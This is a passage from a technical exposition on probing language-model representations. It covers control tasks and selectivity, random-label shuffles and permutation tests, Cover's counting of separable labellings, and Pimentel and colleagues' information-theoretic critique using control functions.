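To resolve the contradiction, Li and colleagues pointed to how much control accuracy fell on the random network. It fell by 67 points for prompting, from 74.5% to 7.7%, compared with 24 points for the MLP and 13 for the linear probe. Because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, they trusted the random-network test instead.

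Their criticism is right, but it doesn't show that prompting avoids memorising. GPT-2's representations can help to identify a word, but they can't contain its arbitrary label. Since prompting gets 74.5% of the control labels right, the prefix must have learned the labels of a great many words during training. It could do this only with a trained network, which is why the random-network test didn't detect it.

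Li and colleagues noted that prompting can't simply be a weaker probe, because a weaker probe would do worse on both networks. They suggested that the prefix modifies the model's internal computations, and that random weights disrupt this. The format may also help, since the prompt repeats the target word just before the prediction.

The comparison between the other two probes has a separate problem, because the MLP received a learned mixture of all of GPT-2's layers while the linear probe received only the last layer. The linear probe's lower control accuracy could therefore come from the layer as well as from its simpler design, and the selectivity scores don't separate the two effects.

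Untrained networks don't always make word identity harder to extract. Control accuracy was higher on Proj0 than on ELMo, probably because Proj0 keeps ELMo's trained word vectors and randomises only what comes after them, while Li and colleagues reset everything.

Wang and colleagues found a third pattern when they trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. The first point was after one training step, when the weights are still almost random. Control scores changed very little after that, and for many properties the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the curve of real scores, but shifted up or down. Their models, texts and probes differed from those of Li and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the different result.

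### What the difference can mean

Selectivity is easiest to interpret when the representation stays the same and only the probe changes. A linear probe and an MLP trained on ELMo1 have equal access to word identity, so the gap between their control task accuracies, 71.2% and 92.8%, reflects a difference between the probes. Hewitt and Liang mainly used selectivity for this kind of comparison, and the criticism from Li and colleagues barely applies to it.

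When the representation changes, higher selectivity can mean that the property became easier to extract, that word identity became harder to extract, or both. With the linear probe, moving from ELMo1 to ELMo2 lowers real-task accuracy by 0.6 points and control-task accuracy by 6.0, so the 5.4-point gain in selectivity comes entirely from the drop in control-task accuracy.

We can make this more precise by measuring in bits. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz replaced accuracy with cross-entropy and subtracted the real task's cross-entropy from the control task's. Let T be the real label, C the control label and R the representation. A probe's cross-entropy is the uncertainty that remains once R is known, plus a penalty K for assigning the wrong probabilities. So

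selectivity in bits = [H(C | R) + K_C] − [H(T | R) + K_T]

Zhu and Rudzicz assumed that the control labels C are independent of the representation R. This makes H(C | R) constant, so selectivity equals the mutual information between the real labels T and R, plus a constant and the difference between the penalties. On their account, selectivity tracks how much information the representation contains about the real labels.

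The assumption fails for control tasks that give each word type a fixed label. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that a contextual vector determines which word it belongs to, and the word determines its control label. H(C | R) is therefore zero, which leaves

selectivity in bits = K_C − K_T − H(T | R)

With ideal probes, both penalties would be zero, and selectivity would be zero or negative. The score can be positive only because the control probe performs worse than the representation allows. Selectivity in bits therefore compares how hard two tasks are for a particular kind of probe trained on a particular amount of data. It is closer to a measure of how easily a probe can extract information than of how much information the representation contains, and its baseline is word memorisation.

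Measuring selectivity in accuracy rather than cross-entropy also changes which probes look good. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 settings and ranked them by selectivity under each measure. The rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 for English and 0.06 for both French and Spanish.

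Selectivity can also be a ratio of errors instead of a difference in accuracies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) scores its regression probes with 1 − (real error / control error), the share of the control task's error that disappears on the real task. Under this formula, Hewitt and Liang's linear probes score 0.90 on both ELMo1 and ELMo2, and 0.85 on Proj0. Their MLP probes still score higher on ELMo2 (0.75) than on ELMo1 (0.63). So for linear probes, the second layer's advantage over the first depends on subtracting accuracies rather than dividing errors, and there is no strong argument for either method.

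Some properties are also bound to have low selectivity. Wang and colleagues found that selectivity was negative throughout training for two properties of dependency trees, the length of a word's link to its parent and the word's depth in the tree. Both depend heavily on the rest of the sentence, so they were harder for a linear probe to predict than a random label assigned to the word. Yet selectivity on both rose steadily as the models trained, which suggests that the models were learning something about them.

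Li and Subramani found low selectivity for lexemes at every depth, and took this to mean that surface correlations explained most of the probes' high accuracy in early layers. But a lexeme is almost the same thing as a word type. In Chinese, where words hardly inflect, the control task is practically the real task with the labels renamed, so selectivity could hardly be far from zero, however well the model represented lexemes. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe's accuracy on Chinese lexemes ranged from 67% to 91%, and its selectivity stayed within 0.3 points of zero.

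High selectivity is also easy to misread. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The linear probe on Proj0 has a selectivity of 20.6, although the recurrent network that produced those vectors was never trained. The score has some meaning because the word vectors fed into the network were trained and carry grammatical information, but it would be a mistake to attribute the score to the network's use of context.

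For similar reasons, no fixed score can serve as a pass mark. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, tested an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and got 96% on part of speech and 63% on the control task. They accepted the 33-point difference as in line with probes that Hewitt and Liang's paper had treated as valid. It matches the score of Hewitt and Liang's best linear probe, but that probe was tested on a different model and corpus, with 45 tags instead of 17. Starace and colleagues also trained on the control task for only as many steps as the real task had needed, which may have stopped the probe before it finished memorising the control labels.

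## Random labels when no word type recurs

Control tasks work for part-of-speech tagging because the same words turn up in training and test sentences. Many probes of current language models predict a property of a whole prompt instead, such as whether a statement is true. The probe gets one vector per prompt, and no prompt appears twice. If each prompt gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises in training will help it on the test set.

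Researchers often run this control anyway and call it a control task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that probing studies report control-task baselines, but its definition of a control task leaves out the fixed label for each word type. A reader who follows the survey will therefore shuffle labels randomly across individual examples, which is a useful check but tests something different from a control task with fixed labels.

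### Perfect in training, chance on the test set

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. With two possible labels, n points have 2ⁿ labellings. In d dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin can separate

C(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

of them. This requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

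Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, retell the proof, which adds one point at a time. For some of the separable labellings of the first n points, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so each of these labellings produces two. Every other labelling fixes the new point's side and produces one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point costs it one dimension of freedom, so there are C(n, d−1) labellings of the kind that doubles. Therefore

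C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

and the formula follows, because a single point can be labelled in two ways. In two dimensions, for example, a line through the origin can produce 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

The share of labellings that are separable, C(n, d)/2ⁿ, equals the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in n−1 coin tosses. It is 1 whenever n is no larger than d, exactly one half when n is 2d, and close to zero soon after that. Many models with around eight billion parameters have 4,096-dimensional activations, which gives these shares:

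| Training prompts | Labellings a linear probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |

Suppose we train a linear probe on 1,000 prompts, representing each prompt as a 4,096-dimensional vector and choosing its label by coin toss. If the vectors are linearly independent and form the rows of a matrix H, the equation Hw = y has a solution w for every list of labels y. The probe can therefore fit any of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible labellings, and it reaches 100% training accuracy on the random labels unless regularisation prevents this.

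We then test the probe on 400 new prompts, also labelled by coin toss. These labels are independent of the prompts and the probe's training data, so each prediction is right with probability one half. The standard deviation of the accuracy on 400 prompts is 2.5 percentage points, so the score will usually fall between 45% and 55%. More generally, if the probe assigns label k to a share q_k of the test prompts, and label k makes up a share p_k of the random labels, its expected accuracy is Σ q_k p_k. With K equally common labels, this is 1/K for every probe.

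An MLP probe would get the same test score, and so would a linear probe limited to ten dimensions, even though the ten-dimensional probe can perfectly fit only about 5 × 10²¹ of the 10³⁰¹ labellings. Held-out accuracy on shuffled labels therefore doesn't measure the enormous differences in capacity between these probes.

Real activations may not exactly meet Cover's condition of general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) describes the condition as weak and says it holds with probability 1 for several common distributions. If the points lie in a subspace, the subspace's dimension replaces d. If our 1,000 vectors filled only 500 dimensions, the probe could fit half of the labellings. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) adds that departures from general position always reduce the number of separable labellings, though the exact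 number is harder to find. Prompts built from one template may produce activations that come close to such a departure. This affects training accuracy, but test accuracy stays at chance.

### Leaks, and scores above chance

If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance by a clear margin, something is wrong with the experiment. Some test examples may also be in the training set with the same shuffled labels. The researcher may have selected features using the labels of the whole dataset, or picked the best layer by its test score. With 400 test prompts and 40 layers whose scores vary independently around 50%, the best layer would score about 55% on average.

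Shuffling the labels doesn't detect leakage between near-duplicates. If two prompts differ by one word, and one is in the training set and the other in the test set, memorising the first helps a probe predict the second's real label. It doesn't help with shuffled labels, because each prompt gets its own random label.

Control tasks sometimes give unexpected scores. In *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022) trained probes to sort words into six very general categories, such as "biological object", so chance is 17%. They generated control tasks automatically with Probe-Ably, a tool presented in *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), and described these tasks as random labels assigned to the data. Subtracting the published selectivities from the accuracies on the real task gives control accuracies of 14% to 22% for linear probes, but up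 to 37% for MLPs.

A probe could hardly score 37% on unseen examples if their labels were independent and random. The labels may have been tied to something that recurred, such as the word, in which case the score measures memorisation, as a control task should. Or the scores may have included training examples. Selectivity means something different in each case, so a paper needs to state what its random labels were attached to.

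### What a p-value from a shuffle supports

Repeating the shuffle many times gives a permutation test. The researcher trains and scores a probe on the real labels, does the same for each shuffled set, and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With ten shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. With 999, it can reach 0.001. If the researcher chose a layer or a penalty by looking at scores, they have to repeat the selection for each shuffle.

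A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the representations, but it doesn't show what relates them. A probe that had only memorised each word's most common tag, or one that detected prompt length, would easily get a small p-value. The p-value also doesn't measure effect size. With 100,000 independent test prompts, an accuracy of 51% on a balanced two-way task would be highly significant even though the probe would be nearly useless.

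The test also assumes that the shuffled items are interchangeable. Suppose a dataset has 250 questions and 185 activation vectors from the model's reasoning on each. If we treat all 46,250 vectors as independent, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so a score of 51% looks like strong evidence. If the probe tends to be right or wrong on all of a question's vectors together, the standard deviation is closer to 3.2 points, and 51% is well within chance variation. In that case, we should shuffle labels between whole questions.

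*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* handles a similar problem well. Its probes predict which states from a model's written reasoning can recover the correct answer in another run. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so chance is 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on one task and tested on another averaged 0.71 when both tasks involved the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when they didn't. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the averages were 0.67 and 0.62.

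Each of the 25 tasks appears in many of the 600 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The test therefore shuffled the six reasoning types over the tasks and recomputed the difference. None of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one, so p was below 0.00001 for both models. This is good evidence that the grouping matters, but something other than reasoning type may explain it. For example, the three arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numeric answers.

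### Random labels in three studies from 2026

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The probes predicted whether five documents contained enough information, too little, or conflicting answers. Their accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. When the researchers shuffled the labels for 13 of the models, accuracy averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013.

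Guessing among three equally common labels on the 1,435 test examples would give an average accuracy of 0.333, with a standard deviation of 0.012. On the control task, the smallest model, with 90 million parameters, scored 0.328, and one with 27 billion scored 0.330. These scores are almost exactly what would be expected from any classifier.

Huq and colleagues concluded that the probes depend on "meaningful evidence-state labels rather than the classifier simply separating arbitrary classes". The shuffle shows that the real labels are related to the activations, and it makes a gross leak of labels unlikely. But a classifier that could separate any arbitrary classes in its training data would also have scored 0.33. The result also doesn't establish what the probes detected. Each conflict example contains a document and a copy with a different answer inserted, so a probe might succeed by detecting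 two nearly identical documents. Shuffling the labels stops every cue from predicting them, including this one. The text-only baselines that Huq and colleagues also ran test for such shortcuts more directly.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked whether models that take both images and text register that an image is missing. Their probes separated activations for real photographs from activations for black images with at least 99% accuracy at the best layer of each of the nine models. To check whether any two sets of inputs would be this easy to separate, they took 1,000 activations from real photographs in each of three models and randomly labelled half of them 0 and half 1. The probes scored 0.478 to 0.486 averaged over layers, and no higher than 0.53 at any layer.

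Random halves of one set of photographs come from the same distribution, so no probe could separate new examples. The objection concerned sets that differ, perhaps only trivially. A better control would compare the photographs with slightly darkened copies. If probes separated those equally well, 99% on black images would be unremarkable. Hong and Quan's other control, which replaces the black images with random noise, is more informative because it changes the kind of blank image.

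One of their results shows that prompts can recur unintentionally. At the first layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the probe scored 0.19, which Hong and Quan describe as chance, although chance for two balanced classes is 0.5. This model adds image information only after its first few layers, so before that point a question with its photograph and the same question with a black image should have identical activations but opposite labels. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorised the training copy gets the test copy wrong. With five random folds, the copies are split this way about 80% of the time, so a perfect memoriser would score about 10%. Memorising questions could only have lowered the probes' scores in this experiment, so it can't explain the 99% results. Keeping both copies of a question in the same fold would have brought the first layer's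 score back to about 0.5.

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained linear probes on a vision-language model's activations to predict the correct answer, A to D, to 191 questions about cluttered images. As a control task, they gave each question a fixed random letter. They reasoned that above-chance accuracy on these letters would come from the probe's own capacity. But each question supplies only one vector to a given probe, so fixing its letter is the same as labelling each vector at random. With about 153 training questions and 2,048 dimensions, the probe could fit any assignment of letters in training, but its expected accuracy on the held-out questions would still be 25%.

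The control was also weak because it used uniformly random letters, while the real answers were 71 As, 70 Bs, 27 Cs and 23 Ds. Always answering A would score 37% on the real task and about 25% on the control, a selectivity of 12 points without using the activations. Permuting the real answers would have prevented this by keeping their frequencies. The lowest real accuracy at the position where the model produces its answer, 48.7%, is therefore less impressive than its reported selectivity of more than 25 points suggests. Some questions may also have offered only two options, which would explain the uneven counts. If so, the control should shuffle answers separately among the two-option and four-option questions, since a probe could gain accuracy just by distinguishing the two kinds of question.

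### Restoring a unit that recurs

Even when prompts don't repeat, parts of them do. Both controls in the chain-of-thought study rely on the position of a state in the written reasoning. Averaged over 25 tasks, the AUROCs were:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

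A plain shuffle would have given 0.5. The scores of 0.615 and 0.599 show that linear probes can memorise some arbitrary labels for positions, so this control measures capacity. The within-position shuffle measures how well a probe can do by learning how often each position succeeds, which is only slightly better than chance. The real scores exceed this control by a mean selectivity of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, which is good evidence that position explains little of the probes' success.

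Qwen's probe nearly failed on one task, which involved judging causes, though the average does not show this. It scored 0.524, only 0.042 above the within-position control and 0.021 below the control with one random label per position.

Question difficulty may still explain the higher scores. Some questions may have many successful states, so a probe could score well by detecting features of easy questions and rating all their states highly. Shuffling labels between questions at the same position also destroys that pattern, so this control can't rule out difficulty as the explanation. Comparing successful and unsuccessful states within each question would rule it out.

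*Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves position in another way. Its probes predict a quantity that changes along a sequence, such as whether a string of bits so far has an odd number of ones. The control swaps the entire series of labels between sequences. This preserves the mix of labels at each position and realistic changes between consecutive labels, but breaks the link between the labels and their sequence. Over ten permutations, the average control accuracy on the odd-or-even task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. Ten permutations are too few for a small p-value, but the gap is large enough that one isn't needed. The control rules out position as the explanation but, like a plain shuffle, it doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise.

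Giving each unit one random label does measure this, and an extension of Cover's result shows what the answer depends on. Rotondo and colleagues counted labellings in which the points come in groups and every point in a group must have the same label. For many randomly placed pairs of vectors with cosine similarity ρ, a linear probe can fit half of the labellings when the number of pairs is about α × d, where

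α = 2 / (3 − 2Ψ) and Ψ = (2/π) arctan √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

Ψ is the probability that a random hyperplane leaves both vectors on the same side. In 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 4,096 pairs when the two vectors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and about 5,800 when ρ is 0.8, and it approaches 8,192 as the vectors become identical. The same probe can therefore memorise labels for more units when the representation places examples of each unit close together. This fits the finding of Li and colleagues that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

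### Choosing the unit

The choice of unit can change the conclusion. Suppose we train a probe to classify statements as true or false, using statements generated from 50 templates. Half of the templates produce true statements 80% of the time, and the other half 20% of the time. The probe scores 85% on new statements from the same templates.

| Control | What the probe can learn | Best expected test accuracy |
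|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffle | Nothing useful | 50% |
| Real labels shuffled within each template | How often each template is true | 80% |
| One random label per template | Each template's arbitrary label | 100% |

The probe's 85% accuracy is 35 points higher than with a plain shuffle, and this gain appears to come from representing truth. If a probe trained on the within-template shuffle reaches its limit, the gain is only 5 points. A score near 100% with one random label per template would show that the probe can identify templates and memorise their labels, which would make the template a serious explanation for the 85%.

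Common candidates for the unit are:

| Unit | How it could help a probe |
|---|---|
| Template | Some sentence patterns mostly produce one label |
| Entity | Several prompts about one person or city share a label |
| Topic | Most chemistry requests in the data are labelled harmful |
| Position | Early states succeed more often than late ones |
| Source dataset | Positive and negative examples come from collections with different formatting |

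A researcher can choose among them as follows:

1. List the units that occur on both sides of the train-test split. Huq and colleagues derived three examples from each question but kept all three on the same side, so their probes could not reuse a label memorised for a question.
2. For each unit, predict every test label from the unit's most common training label. If this lookup scores no better than always guessing the most common label, the unit's identity alone can't explain the probe's success. In Huq and colleagues' data, each of the three source datasets contributes equally to all three labels, so knowing the source gives no advantage.
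3. If the lookup does better and the unit has mixed labels, shuffle the real labels within it, separately in the training and test data. When two units matter, such as template and entity, run a control for each.
4. To measure capacity as well, give each unit one random label. This needs many units. With five topics and two equally likely labels, one draw in sixteen gives every topic the same label, and almost any probe can memorise the others.
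5. Repeat the random draw and report the spread of the scores, because a single draw can be unusually easy or hard.

The within-unit shuffle fails when each unit has only one label, because it leaves the real labels unchanged. If there are many such units, as with entities, the researcher can hold out whole units and test the probe on them. If every positive example comes from one dataset and every negative example from another, no relabelling can separate the property from the source, and the researcher has to collect data in which each source contains both labels.

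## The mutual-information objection and control functions

Control tasks rest on the idea that a probe can be too powerful. Hewitt and Liang wrote that it is "well-known that probes should not be too complex". A year later, Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that if the aim of probing is to find out how much information a representation carries about a label, researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex.

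They still wanted a baseline, but a different one. A control task changes the labels, while their alternative, the control function, changes the representation.

### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

On this view, a probe estimates the mutual information I(T; R) between a label and a representation. Its cross-entropy gives a lower bound, and we can derive that bound by writing the conditional entropy in terms of the true probabilities p(t | r), then multiplying and dividing by the probe's own probabilities q(t | r) inside the logarithm:

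H(T | R) = −E[log₂ p(t | r)] = −E[log₂ q(t | r)] − E[log₂ (p(t | r) / q(t | r))]

Here E is an average over labels and representations drawn from the true distribution. The term −E[log₂ q(t | r)] is the probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R). The last expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, averaged over representations. It is the penalty K for wrong probabilities that appeared in the formula for selectivity in bits. So

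H(T | R) = H_q(T | R) − K

The penalty K is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log₂(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. That average is Σ p × (q/p), which is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. Therefore

I(T; R) = H(T) − H_q(T | R) + K ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The estimate falls short of the true value by exactly K. In the earlier example with nouns and verbs, the underconfident probe gave its guesses a probability of 0.6, but they were right 90% of the time. K is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or 0.33 bits, which is the gap between the probe's estimate of 0.20 bits and the true value of 0.53 bits.

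For a given representation, H(T) and I(T; R) are fixed, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy has the smallest penalty and gives the tightest bound, whether it is linear or has ten hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. By their definition, a probe can learn the task only by finding information that the representation already contains.

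The argument supports choosing the probe that does best on new data, which is not necessarily the largest. A large probe that overfits becomes overconfident, which raises its cross-entropy on new data. The published numbers are not strict lower bounds, because they come from finite test sets and H(T) is itself estimated from label counts. This matters little for English, which has about 25,000 test tokens, but more for Marathi, which has only 412.

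### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel and colleagues then proved a result that seems to undermine probing altogether. Let S be the sentence and BERT(S) the sequence of vectors that BERT computes from it. The vectors cannot contain more information about T than the sentence does, by the data processing inequality. If different sentences always produce different vectors, an inverse function can also recover the sentence from the vectors, and applying that function cannot add information either. So

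I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are equal, so every term between them is equal too. BERT's vectors therefore contain the same amount of information about parts of speech as the sentence itself, regardless of how well BERT was trained. Pimentel and colleagues wrote that, under this definition, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical" because we already know the answer.

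A perfect probe would produce the same number for BERT, for the raw text, and for an untrained network that gives every sentence its own vectors. That number would measure how well English sentences determine parts of speech, which is a property of English rather than the model.

The proof assumes that no two sentences have the same vectors, which Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for decoder-only models. They considered this useful for probing because missing information could then never explain a probe's failure. But for the same reason, a probe's success can't show that training put the information there.

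Coarse rounding limits the result somewhat. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions between prompts at any layer of the Llama 3 and Qwen models it covers, either in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. With 4 bits, a modest number of prompts collided, mostly in deeper layers. In decoder-only models, the theorem also applies only to the text up to a given token, not the whole sentence, because these models compute each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. When GPT-2 reads "love is blind", for example, its vector for "love" contains nothing about the words that follow, so no probe could tell from it that "love" is a noun here.

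Researchers still cite the theorem as a reason to require baselines. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, notes that an expressive enough probe can recover anything computable from the input. It therefore compares its probes with a random-label control and with the strongest classifier it can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

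### The case against control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need baselines but objected to how control tasks are built. They pointed out that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which reaches the accuracy ceiling derived earlier. They considered such a task trivial and unlike natural language.

Hewitt and Liang could accept most of this, because they wanted a task that a probe could solve only by memorising. Memorising from dense vectors is also far from trivial, as their linear probe's control accuracy showed.

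A more serious objection is that control tasks leave out ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. We can measure this mismatch by how much uncertainty about the label remains once the word is known. In a control task, none remains. Pimentel and colleagues estimated 0.26 bits for English parts of speech and 1.01 bits for dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and its parent in the syntax tree, such as subject or object. So the objection is fairly weak for parts of speech and much stronger for properties that depend on the rest of the sentence. This fits the negative selectivity that Wang and colleagues found for a word's depth in the tree.

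Pimentel and colleagues also asked why we should punish memorisation, when learning a language involves memorising many words. But selectivity penalises memorisation by the probe. If the probe learned from its annotated corpus that "dog" is a noun, we learn little about BERT from its success on "dog". The objection works only if we already accept that a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it.

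Pimentel and colleagues also reinterpreted Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo2 with Proj0, in which only the linear probe did better on ELMo2. They concluded that the information was perhaps more accessible in ELMo2, but not absent from Proj0. This is correct, but accessibility is close to what Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure. The two groups disagreed more about what a probe should measure than about how to build one.

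### Control functions and information gain

A control function c takes a representation and returns a version with some of its information removed. The information gain is how much more the full representation tells us about the label:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The true gain is never negative, by the data processing inequality. Since R determines c(R), the chain rule for mutual information gives I(T; R) = I(T; c(R)) + I(T; R | c(R)). The gain is therefore I(T; R | c(R)), the information about T that the representation adds when its control version is already known.

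Pimentel and colleagues used control functions that remove context. In principle, such a function maps a contextual vector back to its word type and then replaces the word with a vector that is the same in every sentence. In practice the experimenter knows which word each vector came from and can look up the replacement directly. They tried three kinds of replacement:

- fastText vectors, which come from a method that learns word vectors from large amounts of text and builds them partly from fragments of words
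- "one-hot" vectors, which start out random for each word type and which training adjusts along with the probe
- random vectors, which stay fixed throughout training

If every word type has its own vector, all three contain the same information, which is the word's identity. The true gain is therefore the same for all three. It equals I(T; S | W), the information that the sentence S adds about the label T once the word W is known. Like the result of a perfect probe, this gain is a fact about the language, and it cannot exceed H(T | W), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the word is known.

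### Results in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings, selected the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of both the word and its parent, so it did not have to find the parent.

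The table gives the uncertainty about parts of speech that remained given each kind of vector, and the gain over fastText as a percentage of the label entropy H(T).

| Language | Training tokens | Left by BERT (bits) | Left by fastText (bits) | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4% | 12.2% |
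| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1% | 6.2% |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.8% | 8.6% |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −2.0% | 3.1% |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −2.0% | 2.2% |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −3.5% | 1.6% |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2% | 1.2% |

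(The training tokens are those for part of speech. The dependency data are slightly smaller.)

BERT did better than fastText on part-of-speech labelling in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency labelling in all eleven, but by at most about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part-of-speech labelling may be a poor task for studying contextual vectors.

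The percentages understate BERT's advantage over fastText because they divide the gain by the total entropy of the labels. For English dependency labels, the total entropy is 4.48 bits. fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT's gain is 12% of the total entropy but 55% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. For English parts of speech, the gain is 4.4% of the total entropy and about 41% of the remaining uncertainty.

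The baseline is also not very simple, since fastText was trained on a large amount of text in each language. Compared with one-hot vectors, BERT's gain ranges from 6.9% to 31.4% on part of speech and from 11.9% to 33.7% on dependency labels. Part of that gain comes from words missing from the probe's training data, not from context. A probe on one-hot vectors can only guess the labels of these words, while BERT and fastText both provide useful vectors for them.

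### Why some gains are negative

A negative gain would mean that removing information from a vector made it more informative, which is impossible. The negative numbers come from the probes. Each cross-entropy includes a penalty for wrong probabilities, so

estimated gain = true gain + K_control − K_BERT

where K_control is the penalty of the probe on the control vectors and K_BERT is the penalty of the probe on BERT. The estimate is negative when K_BERT exceeds K_control by more than the true gain.

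In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. BERT's vectors identify the word and also contain other information, so a perfect probe on BERT would leave at most 0.23 bits. The BERT probe left 0.36 bits. It therefore missed at least 0.13 bits of information in the vectors, more than a third of its cross-entropy. The fastText vectors may have been easier to learn from because Turkish suffixes carry a lot of information about a word's part of speech, and fastText builds its vectors partly from such fragments.

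Positive gains can be just as wrong, though the error is harder to notice. A gain is the difference between two lower bounds, which is not itself a bound. Improving the probe on BERT raises the estimate, but so does training the control probe badly. Researchers have to tune both probes equally well to avoid inflating the gain.

The English results on part of speech suggest how large the errors are. BERT's estimated gain is 0.16 bits over fastText, 0.41 over one-hot vectors and 0.48 over fixed random vectors. In theory these are three estimates of the same quantity, which cannot exceed the uncertainty about the part of speech that remains once the word is known, or about 0.26 bits. In Korean, even the gain over fastText is 0.27 bits, against an estimated limit of 0.14. These limits are probably too low, because a word that occurs only once in a corpus looks unambiguous. But the differences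 between the three English gains don't depend on the limit, and must come from how well the probes learned from each kind of vector.

So the experiment mostly compared how easily an MLP can learn to tag from different vectors with limited data. Pimentel and colleagues recognised this problem. They said the negative gains showed the need for a formal definition of ease of extraction, and recommended that future work pursue one.

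### Do control tasks and control functions have the same error?

Later in 2020, Zhu and Rudzicz defended Hewitt and Liang in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They rearranged the equation for a probe's cross-entropy as

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + K

A low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a small penalty K. Zhu and Rudzicz matched the first with Hewitt and Liang's explanation that the representation is rich, and the second with their explanation that the probe learns the task. They concluded that the dichotomy was valid after all.

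The equation is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they wanted. Reducing K moves the probe's score closer to the limit set by the representation, but never past it. Among probes for one representation, the one with the lowest cross-entropy also has the smallest K, so the rule of Pimentel and colleagues picks the right probe. K is a problem when we compare representations, because a probe can come close to the limit on one and fall far short on another, as in the Turkish result.

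Their larger claim was that selectivity and information gain are nearly equivalent. If we measure both in bits, each differs from the quantity it should estimate by a difference between two penalties:

- information gain: K_T − K_c(R)
- selectivity: K_T − K_C, plus a constant

Here K_T is the penalty on the real task, K_c(R) is the penalty when the probe receives the control function's output, and K_C is the penalty on the control task. Belinkov's survey accepts the argument and describes the two criteria as almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically", but neither the theoretical nor the empirical claim is well supported.

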